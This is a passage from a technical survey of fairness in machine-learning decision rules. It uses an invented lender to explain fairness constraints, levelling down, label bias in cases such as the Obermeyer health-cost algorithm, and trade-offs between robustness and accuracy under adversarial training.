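| Equalized odds | 70% | 63.3% | 80% | 80% | 69.3% |

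Under equal opportunity, the lender approves everyone in A who scores 0.8 but only about 47 of the 200 who score 0.6, chosen by lottery or some other tie-breaker. Under demographic parity, every shared approval rate from 60% to 70% gives the same accuracy, because each extra approval in A goes to someone who scores 0.8, which adds 0.6 correct decisions on average, and the matching approval in B goes to someone who scores 0.2, which subtracts 0.6.

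Under equalized odds, the lender approves only the top scorers in A. In B it approves all the top scorers, along with 78% of those who score 0.6 and 25% of those who score 0.2. It therefore refuses 67 people in B who have a 60% chance of repaying and lends to 100 who have a 20% chance. The lender could make better decisions about B, but then B's error rates would no longer match A's.

Predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay equally often in each group, would hurt B. The way to achieve it that loses the least accuracy is to refuse 214 of B's 300 applicants with a score of 0.6. Accuracy falls only to 72.9%, but B's approval rate drops from 60% to 39%. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that group-specific cutoffs are optimal for a wide family of fairness measures. It also proves that under certain conditions the best rule for a group approves people *below* a cutoff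 instead of above it, so a rule can be optimal in this sense and still be hard to justify to an applicant.

All these rules require the lender to know each applicant's group and to use it. Menon and Williamson work out what to do otherwise. Let r(x) be the probability that someone with features x repays, and q(x) the probability that such a person belongs to A. The best rule approves the person if

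r(x) > c + λ(q(x) − k),

where c is the ordinary cutoff, λ sets how strongly the lender enforces demographic parity, and k is a constant. The more an applicant looks like a member of A, the higher the cutoff. If the features reveal the group, q(x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives two fixed cutoffs. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of correction to several protected traits at once.

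A fairness constraint can reduce accuracy much more when the lender can't see which group an applicant belongs to. If the lender could see only the score, the most accurate rule with demographic parity would be to approve everyone, which is 60% accurate. With separate cutoffs for each group, it can reach 70%.

### Enforcing a constraint during training

Instead of moving the cutoffs, one can build the constraint into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known general method, which turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary learning problems that existing software can solve. It does this by penalizing unfairness and repeatedly adjusting the penalty. With two groups of equal size and demographic parity as the constraint, the penalty reduces to a single number δ, and the method works as follows.

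1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Give each past record two costs. Approving costs 1 if the person defaulted and 0 if they repaid, plus δ for a member of A or minus δ for a member of B. Refusing costs 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted.
3. Label each record with the cheaper decision, and weight it by the difference between the two costs. With δ = 0.3, a member of A who repaid gets the label "approve" and a weight of 0.7, while one who defaulted gets "refuse" and a weight of 1.3.
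4. Train an ordinary model on the weighted records.
5. If the model approves A more often than B, raise δ. If it approves B more often, lower δ. Then go back to step 2.
6. Stop when neither a different model nor a different price would improve matters by more than a small tolerance. For each new applicant, pick one of the trained models at random and use its decision.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the penalty for violating the constraint, up to some maximum. The average of their moves approaches an equilibrium, which gives the most accurate randomized rule that satisfies the constraint.

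If the invented lender's features include the group, a penalty of δ moves the cutoff to 0.5 + δ/2 in A and 0.5 − δ/2 in B. The decisions don't change until δ reaches 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the model approves 70% of A and 60% of B, so δ keeps rising. Just above 0.6, the model refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B, so δ falls again and ends up hovering around 0.6. The final rule uses the first of these models ten times out of eleven and the second the rest of the time. Each group then has an approval rate of 63.6%, and accuracy is 70%, the highest that demographic parity allows.

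The lottery is hard to justify to applicants, however, because one in eleven of A's best applicants is refused on an unlucky draw. For anyone who wants a single model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a range of penalties for departing from parity and choosing among the resulting models. But for the lender, none of these models achieves parity. The closest has a gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 73%.

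The method can handle demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It cannot handle calibration or predictive parity, because those compare people who received the same score or decision, and that set of people changes with every new model. It requires people's group membership during training but not for decisions about new applicants. Its fairness guarantee is weakest for small minorities, because for most kinds of model the margin of error roughly doubles if a group has a quarter as many records.

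### Levelling down

Under equal opportunity, the lender refuses 153 members of group A whom it would otherwise have approved, and 92 of them would have repaid. It approves no additional members of group B, so the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay become equal only because A's rate falls.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. The term covers cases where making the better-off group worse off doesn't help the other group and only reduces the measured gap. It happens because most methods select the most accurate rule with no gap. Refusing someone in A who scores 0.6 reduces accuracy less than approving someone in B who scores 0.2, so the lender closes the gap by refusing people in A. Under equalized odds, the lender levels down both groups, since good borrowers in B also become less likely to get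 a loan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people needlessly, for example by missing more cancers in one group during screening. They also argue that it fails to treat the people affected with equal concern, can stigmatise the group it is supposed to help, and wastes an opportunity to reduce real inequality. Many theories of justice do not support it either, because they value improving the position of the worst-off or ensuring that everyone has enough, and a smaller gap does neither by itself.

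This seems right for the invented lender, which can make as many loans as it likes. It applies less to a programme with a fixed number of places, where refusing one person makes room for another. Equality then requires moving places from one group to the other.

As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, which a regulator could require every group to reach instead of requiring equal rates. Suppose the lender must approve at least 90% of the good borrowers in each group. It can keep its decisions for A unchanged, but it has to approve another 150 people in B, all with a score of 0.2. Accuracy falls to 70.5%. Raising B to A's rate of 97.1% takes 329 extra loans and lowers accuracy to 65.1%, compared with 73.5% for levelling down.

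Levelling up therefore costs the lender far more, and it is not obviously good for B. Of the 329 new borrowers, 263 would default, which would damage their credit records and perhaps leave them with debts they cannot pay. Minimum rates are more attractive in medical screening, where the downside of finding more cancers is extra follow-up tests for healthy people.

Better information would be a better remedy, and Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in it before adjusting any cutoffs. Suppose the lender starts collecting rent payments and finds that the 400 people in B with a score of 0.2 consist of 100 who repay 65% of the time and 300 who repay 5% of the time. Approving the 100 raises the share of B's good borrowers who get loans from 84% to 97%, almost exactly the rate in A. It also raises accuracy from 75% to 76.5%. This is consistent with the theorem about constraints because the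 theorem applies to a fixed set of features.

### How large the cost is in practice

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of fairness to a lender from 301,536 credit scores collected in 2003. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The lender earns most by setting the cutoff for each racial group at that level of risk. With one cutoff for everyone, it would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

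Corbett-Davies and colleagues also found that fairness constraints would lead to substantially more violent crime, using the records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained a model to predict arrests for violent crime, then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. A single cutoff for everyone would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. They estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under demographic parity than under the single cutoff, 7% more under equal false positive rates, and 4% more if black and white defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions were detained at equal rates. Demographic parity would also mean that 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single cutoff would have released. These estimates treat arrests as a reliable record of crime, which they may not be.

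Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, got a very different result. They studied four settings in which an organisation can help only a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, offering mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail
- San Jose, California, choosing which apartment buildings to inspect for serious safety violations
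- El Salvador's education ministry, supporting 10,000 students at risk of dropping out
- a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 teachers' funding requests on the website DonorsChoose.

In each setting they compared groups by recall, the share of cases in need that the programme reaches, so their fairness criterion was equal opportunity. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that were in need. To imitate real use, they chose separate cutoffs for each group using one period's data, then tested them on data from a later period.

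Before any adjustment, recall in the jail project was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in the school project was as large as 250%. Separate cutoffs removed most of the difference and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of these changes was statistically significant, but some projects covered only a few time periods, so the small size of the changes is better evidence that the cutoffs had little effect on precision.

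Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the losses in accuracy were small partly because places were scarce. A programme that can help only a few people selects from the top of the ranking, where there are plenty of similar cases just above and just below the cutoff, so swapping some for others loses little accuracy. For example, suppose the invented lender has money for only 500 loans. It can fill them all from the 1,000 applicants who score 0.8, and if it chooses 292 from A and 208 from B, it satisfies equal opportunity by reaching the same share of good borrowers in each group. Precision is 80% with or without the constraint. If the lender has money for 1,500 loans, the same constraint lowers precision from 73.3% to 70.5%, because it now has to replace people who score 0.6 with people who score 0.2.

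They also expect fairness constraints to lose more accuracy where a model predicts much worse for one group than for another. So their result probably holds for many assistance programmes, but it does not show that a bank that approves most applicants or a court that detains a third of defendants could meet such constraints with little loss of accuracy.

How large the loss looks also depends on the units. Equal opportunity lowers the invented lender's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which means refusing 92 people who would have repaid. Broward County's figures look large partly because they measure crimes rather than percentage points of accuracy.

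### Which method loses the least

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, with 7,918 to 60,420 records each. They predicted people's income and whether they reoffended, passed the bar exam or had a prestigious occupation. Almost every method they tried could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger when predicting occupation. Their own method generally matched or beat the others, including post-processing.

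Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a different conclusion about post-processing. In every case, taking the single most accurate model and giving each group its own cutoff did at least as well as every other method they tested, within the margin of error. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets and compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including Agarwal and colleagues' method, using equalized odds as the fairness criterion. Most of the data came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task.

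They blame post-processing's poor reputation on two mistakes. First, researchers usually required it to achieve exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap. Even a small gap can help a lot, because it may remove the need for a lottery. Second, researchers compared methods that started from different models, so a new method may beat post-processing simply because its underlying scores are better.

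Cruz and Hardt correct for the second mistake with a procedure they call unprocessing. They take the scores from a model trained to be fair and choose the cutoffs that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are. They can then post-process the same scores and compare the result with the original model at the same level of fairness.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Some of these models were more accurate on new data than ordinary ones. This does not contradict the theorem, since real training finds a good rule rather than the best possible one. Cruz and Hardt think extra computing may be part of the explanation, because training with Agarwal and colleagues' method takes about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

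The evidence for post-processing is strong for data in tables, which lenders and welfare agencies mostly use, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Where that is illegal or impossible, training with a constraint is still useful.

### Equally accurate models can differ in fairness

In theory, fairness constraints can reduce accuracy, yet several studies find almost no loss. These findings can be consistent with the theory for two reasons. The frontier is often nearly flat at its most accurate end, so the first improvements in fairness reduce accuracy very little. Most models in use are also probably not on the frontier, because their developers had limited data and never looked for fairer versions. If the invented lender had started with a model that had an accuracy of 72% and a gap of 30 points,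 it could have improved on both measures by switching to the rule with an accuracy of 73% and a gap of 10 points.

Developers also have more choice than they may realise, because many models can be equally accurate but differ in their predictions for particular people or whole groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. For example, the lender with money for 500 loans could pick 350 people from A and 150 from B, or 292 from A and 208 from B, and its precision would be 80% either way.

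Whether fairness constraints reduce accuracy matters under US discrimination law because someone challenging a model can point to an alternative that serves the business equally well with less disparity. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) ask when such an alternative exists and whether a company could find it. They define disparity as the gap in approval rates between groups.

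Laufer and colleagues prove that, unless a company's model is already extremely accurate, different base rates among its groups do not imply that reducing the gap must make the model less accurate. A perfect model for the invented lender would approve 70% of A and 50% of B. Changing 200 of its 2,000 decisions would close the gap and leave the model 90% accurate. So for any model with an accuracy of 90% or less, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap.

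But making those decisions could require knowing in advance who will repay. The lender's current accuracy is 75%, and with only its three scores it cannot do better than 70% without a gap. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may be unable to reach every combination their theorem allows. The theorem is a good answer to a company that points only to base rates, but not to one that can show its model already makes the best use of the available information.

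Computational difficulty is also a poor excuse for a company not to search at all for the least discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The company has to approve or refuse each type of applicant as a block, so the problem resembles picking coins from a pile so that they add up to an exact sum. However, if the company knows how likely each type is to repay, it can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes.

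Even a crude search can find a fairer model. On a standard dataset for predicting income, Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data, then kept the version with the smallest gap between groups on a separate set of records. The more versions they tried, the smaller the chosen model's gap on new data was on average, and accuracy did not fall, at least on this dataset.

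It is harder to prove that an alternative is better. With enough flexibility, anyone can build a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap between groups on another, for instance by memorising who repaid in the first and approving everyone in the second. Such a rule would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to consider how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future, and should be suspicious if it is much more complicated than the original.

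*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test for whether a model has a less discriminatory alternative. Such an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. The test assumes that no alternative exists and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they do not, that may only mean there are too few records to tell. This is a particular problem for lenders because they have no outcomes for the people they refused.

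## When the recorded outcomes are themselves biased

The accuracy figures so far assume that the records are correct, so that anyone recorded as defaulting did default. If some records are wrong, a model's recorded accuracy (the share of its decisions that match the records) can differ from its true accuracy (the share that match what happened or would have happened). Researchers can usually measure only recorded accuracy, because their test records come from the same source as their training records.

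Systematic error in recorded outcomes is called label bias. Unlike data poisoning, it doesn't require anyone to tamper with the data.

### How records go wrong

Sometimes an organisation accurately records the wrong thing. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data show only whom the police arrested. Arrest is then a proxy target, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. It is a biased one if the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, because the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, make this precise. Let Y be the true outcome, and let s be the best possible prediction of the proxy from a person's features and group. The proxy is biased if

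E[Y ∣ s, G = A] ≠ E[Y ∣ s, G = B].

Among people with the same score, the outcome that matters differs by group. Even a model that predicts the proxy perfectly has this fault, and testing the model against the proxy will not reveal it.

In other cases the people who create the labels are prejudiced. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of software that learns to score CVs from a hiring manager's past scores. If the manager marked down good applicants from one group, the software will too, and this will raise its recorded accuracy because accuracy is measured against the manager's scores.

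Some outcomes are missing altogether, because a lender sees repayments only from people it approved. This is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a loan officer used to interview the invented lender's 300 applicants in B who have a 60% chance of repaying. She approved 100 of them, of whom 80 repaid, and refused 200, of whom 100 would have repaid. The records show a repayment rate of 80%, so past strictness towards B makes B look *better* than it is. From these records, the lender can tell only that the true rate for all 300 is somewhere between 27% and 93%. It also can't check equal opportunity, which depends on how many good borrowers it refused. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but some of them would default.

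*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares label bias with the more familiar problem of having too few records from a disadvantaged group. Using seven datasets, the researchers either removed some or all of the group's training records or changed its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Wrong labels did more damage than missing records, which harmed fairness less than the literature generally assumes. However, one of the datasets is COMPAS, where the outcome is arrest, so some of the labels treated as correct may also have been biased.

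### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of a biased proxy comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

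Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

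This happened because the algorithm predicted next year's medical costs, not illness, and it predicted them well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an audit of costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get even for people with insurance, and that patients' distrust and discrimination by doctors also contribute.

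To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which no hospital has in advance.

A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

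| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When accuracy is measured by illness, the model that selects the most Black patients is also the most accurate. The apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy in the first column comes from using cost as the target.

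Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target is still a proxy, because doctors can only record the conditions they diagnose. If they diagnose Black patients less often, even these figures understate the gap.

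### A constraint that raises true accuracy

When a bad target can't be replaced, a fairness constraint can sometimes make up for it. Suppose the invented lender's records are correct for A, but a random quarter of the loans that members of B repaid appear as defaults. If r(x) is the true chance that an applicant with features x repays, and ν is the share of repaid loans recorded wrongly, the recorded repayment rate for such applicants is (1 − ν)r(x). For the 300 people in B with a true rate of 60%, the recorded rate is 45%, so a lender that approves anyone above 50% will refuse them all.

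The table compares four rules for this lender, each chosen to be as accurate as possible on the biased records.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 30% | 72.3% | 72% |
| Equal opportunity | 74.7% | 60% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | 65.8% | 70% |
| No constraint, group left out of the model | 90% | 60% | 70.8% | 75% |

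Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 3 points when measured against the biased labels, but raises it by 1.5 points when measured against the true outcomes. When the labels were correct, the same constraint lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Demographic parity is less accurate than no constraint by either measure, so biased labels do not justify every constraint.

Leaving the group out of the model works best here. The lender then pools A's correct records with B's, and the recorded repayment rate for the middle score comes to 51%, just enough for approval. Including the group can fix scores that are wrong for that group when the labels are correct, as it would for women scored by COMPAS, but it helps the model learn the bias when the labels are biased. Mhasawade and colleagues likewise warn that fitting a separate model to each group can introduce unfairness in the true outcome.

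### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity can undo label bias completely under certain assumptions. In their model, B makes up a share r of the population. The best possible rule approves the same fraction of each group, and for each person it is wrong with the same probability η, whatever their features. This implies that the groups have equal base rates. The training data for A are sound. In B, each person with a good outcome stays in the data with probability β₊, and each person with a bad outcome with probability β₋. A share ν of the remaining good outcomes is then recorded as bad. With unlimited data, the most accurate rule on these records that satisfies equal opportunity is the best true rule if

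(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The constrained learner refuses everyone if the first condition fails badly enough to make its left side negative, and approves everyone if the second condition fails that badly. When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is.

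The proof depends on the errors affecting B's good borrowers at random. If a quarter of them disappear from the records regardless of their features, a rule approves the same share of those that remain. So the best rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. To satisfy equal opportunity, a rule that refuses all of B would have to refuse all of A too, which would be very inaccurate because A's records are plentiful and correct.

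Other remedies are less reliable. Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because good borrowers recorded as defaulters make the best rule's false positive rate look too high in B. Demographic parity fails when good borrowers are missing from B's records, because the best rule then approves a smaller share of the people who remain. Giving B's recorded successes more weight, until B's base rate matches A's, corrects for missing records or wrong labels alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose B has 100 good and 300 bad borrowers, but the records omit 200 of the bad ones and list half of the good ones as defaulters. The records then show 50 good borrowers out of 200, still a quarter, so the method changes nothing.

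The theorem's assumptions are strict. The invented lender's groups have different base rates, so equal opportunity gets it to only 73.5% instead of 75%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of data and any class of models, but still requires the best classifier to be fair.

Assuming that the errors are random may be an even bigger assumption, since a prejudiced official probably has the most influence over borderline cases. In the lender example, 125 of B's repaid loans are recorded as defaults. If all 125 borrowers had the middle score, the unconstrained rule would make the same decisions as before, with a true accuracy of 72%. But requiring equal opportunity would now lower true accuracy to 65.8%, because the lender would close the recorded gap between the groups by refusing good borrowers in A.

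### Simulations and ideal data

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested these ideas in simulations, where they knew the true labels. They generated some datasets. For others, they treated the labels in the COMPAS data as correct and then added bias. Their fairness criterion was demographic parity, and they initially made the groups' true outcomes equal.

Fairer models sometimes looked less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary model when scored against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. When Wick and colleagues used COMPAS data in which the groups really did differ, fairness lowered true accuracy at low levels of label bias and raised it only once there was enough bias. The invented lender has a similar threshold under equal opportunity. If fewer than one in six of B's repaid loans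 are mislabelled, the unconstrained lender still makes the right decisions and the constraint only does harm.

They also made examples of good outcomes from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data. Two standard fairness methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Enforcing parity on separate, unlabelled data from a representative set of people avoided this. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, called the assumption that such data are fair a critical limitation. A lender at least has the features of everyone who applied, including those it refused, but applicants may not be representative either.

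Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, instead assume that the labels are correct and that the features are less informative for the disadvantaged group. In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which wrongly reject 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people, respectively. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates but reduces accuracy in the disadvantaged group from 93.3% to 90.9%.

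Dutta and colleagues then imagine ideal data in which the exam works equally well for both groups. On those data a cutoff of 2 is the most accurate for everyone, so fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. They prove that such ideal data always exist, so their existence is no evidence that the real data are biased. They also acknowledge that there may be many versions of the ideal data. An employer still has to choose among real applicants using the real exam, and there the lower cutoff lets in more unqualified people.

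Their more practical result is that adding a feature makes a group's outcomes easier to predict exactly when the feature carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the example, adding a second exam on which qualified people score one point higher on average would raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group under equal opportunity from 90.9% to 92.7%.

### Can anyone tell whether the labels are biased?

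A sceptic might object that label bias can rarely be measured, so anyone whose fairness constraint makes a model less accurate can blame the labels. This is partly right, because biased records from a group with a high repayment rate can look exactly like correct records from a group with a low one. Blum and Stangl suggest estimating the share of wrong labels by comparing the groups' base rates, but this works only if the true rates are equal. For the invented lender's original records, which were correct, the method would imply that 29% of B's repaid loans were mislabelled.

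Measuring the bias requires information beyond the recorded outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure it because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. This may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three health-care targets from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, AEquity can compare only the targets it is given, and all of them might be biased. Mhasawade and colleagues show that a second measure can reveal unfairness if that measure is unbiased, but finding no unfairness with a noisy measure does not prove that a model is fair.

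The lender could compare a sample of recorded defaults with bank statements. If a quarter of B's repaid loans were mislabelled, about 20 of every 100 recorded defaults in B would turn out to be repaid loans, and none in A would. The check would also show whether the errors were spread evenly or concentrated in borderline cases, which determines whether equal opportunity helps. Anyone who defends a constraint by pointing to label bias should be able to say roughly how many labels are wrong and whose they are. The lender's claim that a constraint reduces accuracy needs the same check, since it assumes the records are right. If the check finds errors, correcting the labels is better than adding a constraint, because it would bring the lender back to 75%.

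## Small changes to the input and unequal protection between groups

Accuracy, even when measured against correct records, doesn't show how easily a right decision could have gone wrong. A typing error or a little tampering might have changed it. Robust error takes this into account. It is the share of people whose decision is wrong, or would become wrong after some change to their data within a fixed limit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

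robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but who are close enough to the cutoff for an allowed change to flip the decision.

Suppose a small change to an application can move the invented lender's score by up to 0.15 in either direction. With a cutoff of 0.5, such a change can flip the decision only for people who score 0.6, who make up 20% of group A and 30% of group B. Of these people, 120 in A and 180 in B would repay, so refusing them would be a new error. The others would default, so approving them is already an error.

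| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| Boundary error | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| Robust error | 36% | 44% | 40% |

The groups are 2 points apart on ordinary error and 8 points apart on robust error. The difference is larger still among good borrowers whom the lender approves, since a small change to the input could make 18% of them lose their loans in group A and 43% in group B.

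Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this kind of difference robustness bias. Let d(x) be the distance from a person's features x to the nearest point where the decision changes, and let τ be the size of the allowed change. Their measure compares the share of correctly classified people who are out of reach:

RB(τ) = |P(d(x) > τ ∣ correct, G = A) − P(d(x) > τ ∣ correct, G = B)|.

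For the lender the shares are 84% in A and 76% in B.

Two models can make the same decisions but differ in robustness bias. The lender could lower its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing any decision, because nobody scores in between, and a change of 0.15 would then flip nobody's decision. This improvement is possible only because the example has just three scores. Most lenders have applicants at nearly every score, so moving the cutoff mainly changes who is near it.

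Nanda and colleagues looked for robustness bias in neural networks that sort photographs. Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for such networks, so they estimated it from above, using the size of a change that did fool the network, and from below, using a method that guarantees with high probability that smaller changes will not. In networks that guessed people's age group from their faces, photographs labelled "Black" were less robust than the rest in every network, and those labelled "Asian" were more robust. For some age groups the direction depended on the network. Robustness bias therefore seems to come partly from the data and partly from the model, which means that a lender would have to measure it for its own model. (Nanda and colleagues regard guessing age from faces as a flawed task and used it only as a demonstration.)

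*Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) reports that networks that compress and reconstruct images were less robust for women than for men. A setting that improved robustness overall still left the networks less robust for older women than for other groups.

### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to altered records instead of the originals. It works as follows.

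1. Take a batch of past records and their outcomes.
2. For each record, search for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. The usual search moves the features a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls them back if they have gone past the limit, and repeats.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered records, keeping the original outcomes as the right answers.
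4. Go back to step 1 and search again, because the old changes may no longer fool the new model.

If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L for the loss and ε for the limit, this procedure looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The search makes training slow, typically more than ten times slower than usual according to Zhang and colleagues, although faster versions exist.

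Training a model to withstand small changes to its input can also make it less accurate on unaltered data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that in some cases no training method can avoid this loss of accuracy. Suppose we adapt their example to loan applicants. One feature, equal to +1 or −1, is hard to alter and matches the outcome for 95% of people. Another 100 features each average 0.3 among people who repay and −0.3 among people who default, with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the outcome correctly 99.9% of the time.

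If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6, the weak features of someone who repays look exactly like those of someone who defaults, and the accuracy of a model that averages them falls to 0.1%. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No model can be highly accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack in this example. Tsipras and colleagues show that, with these numbers, a model with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so a model that is 99% accurate can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. To reach 99%, the model must rely on the weak features in at least about four-fifths of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. An attacker can make the weak features contradict the strong one for the 95% of people whose strong feature is right, and the model will then wrongly rely on the weak features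 just as often. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the population itself.

Results may be better on real data. Tsipras and colleagues found that when training records were scarce, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more records, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced ordinary accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues developed a method, TRADES, that lets developers adjust the trade-off. It minimizes the loss on the original data plus a penalty for predictions that change when the input does. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, raising the weight on the penalty from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 27% to 51% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91% to 82%. On handwritten digits, the same adjustment lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage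 point.

Part of the loss in accuracy on photographs came from having too few training images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that in one set-up, extra unlabelled images raised ordinary accuracy from 82% to 90% and robust accuracy from 52% to 59%. So a trade-off measured in one experiment isn't necessarily unavoidable.

### Why the harder class loses out

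These averages hide large differences between classes, the categories a model has to tell apart, such as borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that adversarial training favours the class that is easier to recognise and makes the model worse on the harder one.

They prove this for linear models and two equally common, normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. In a simple case with one feature, the easy class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The model assigns everything above a cutoff to the hard class. If an attacker can shift the feature by 1, the most robust cutoff is the one that would be best without an attack if the averages were −1 and 1. When the averages are closer together, the easy class is more likely over a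 larger share of the range between them, so the cutoff moves towards the hard class.

| | Most accurate cutoff (−0.34) | Most robust cutoff (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, easy class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary error, hard class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary error, average | 8.5% | 10.1% |
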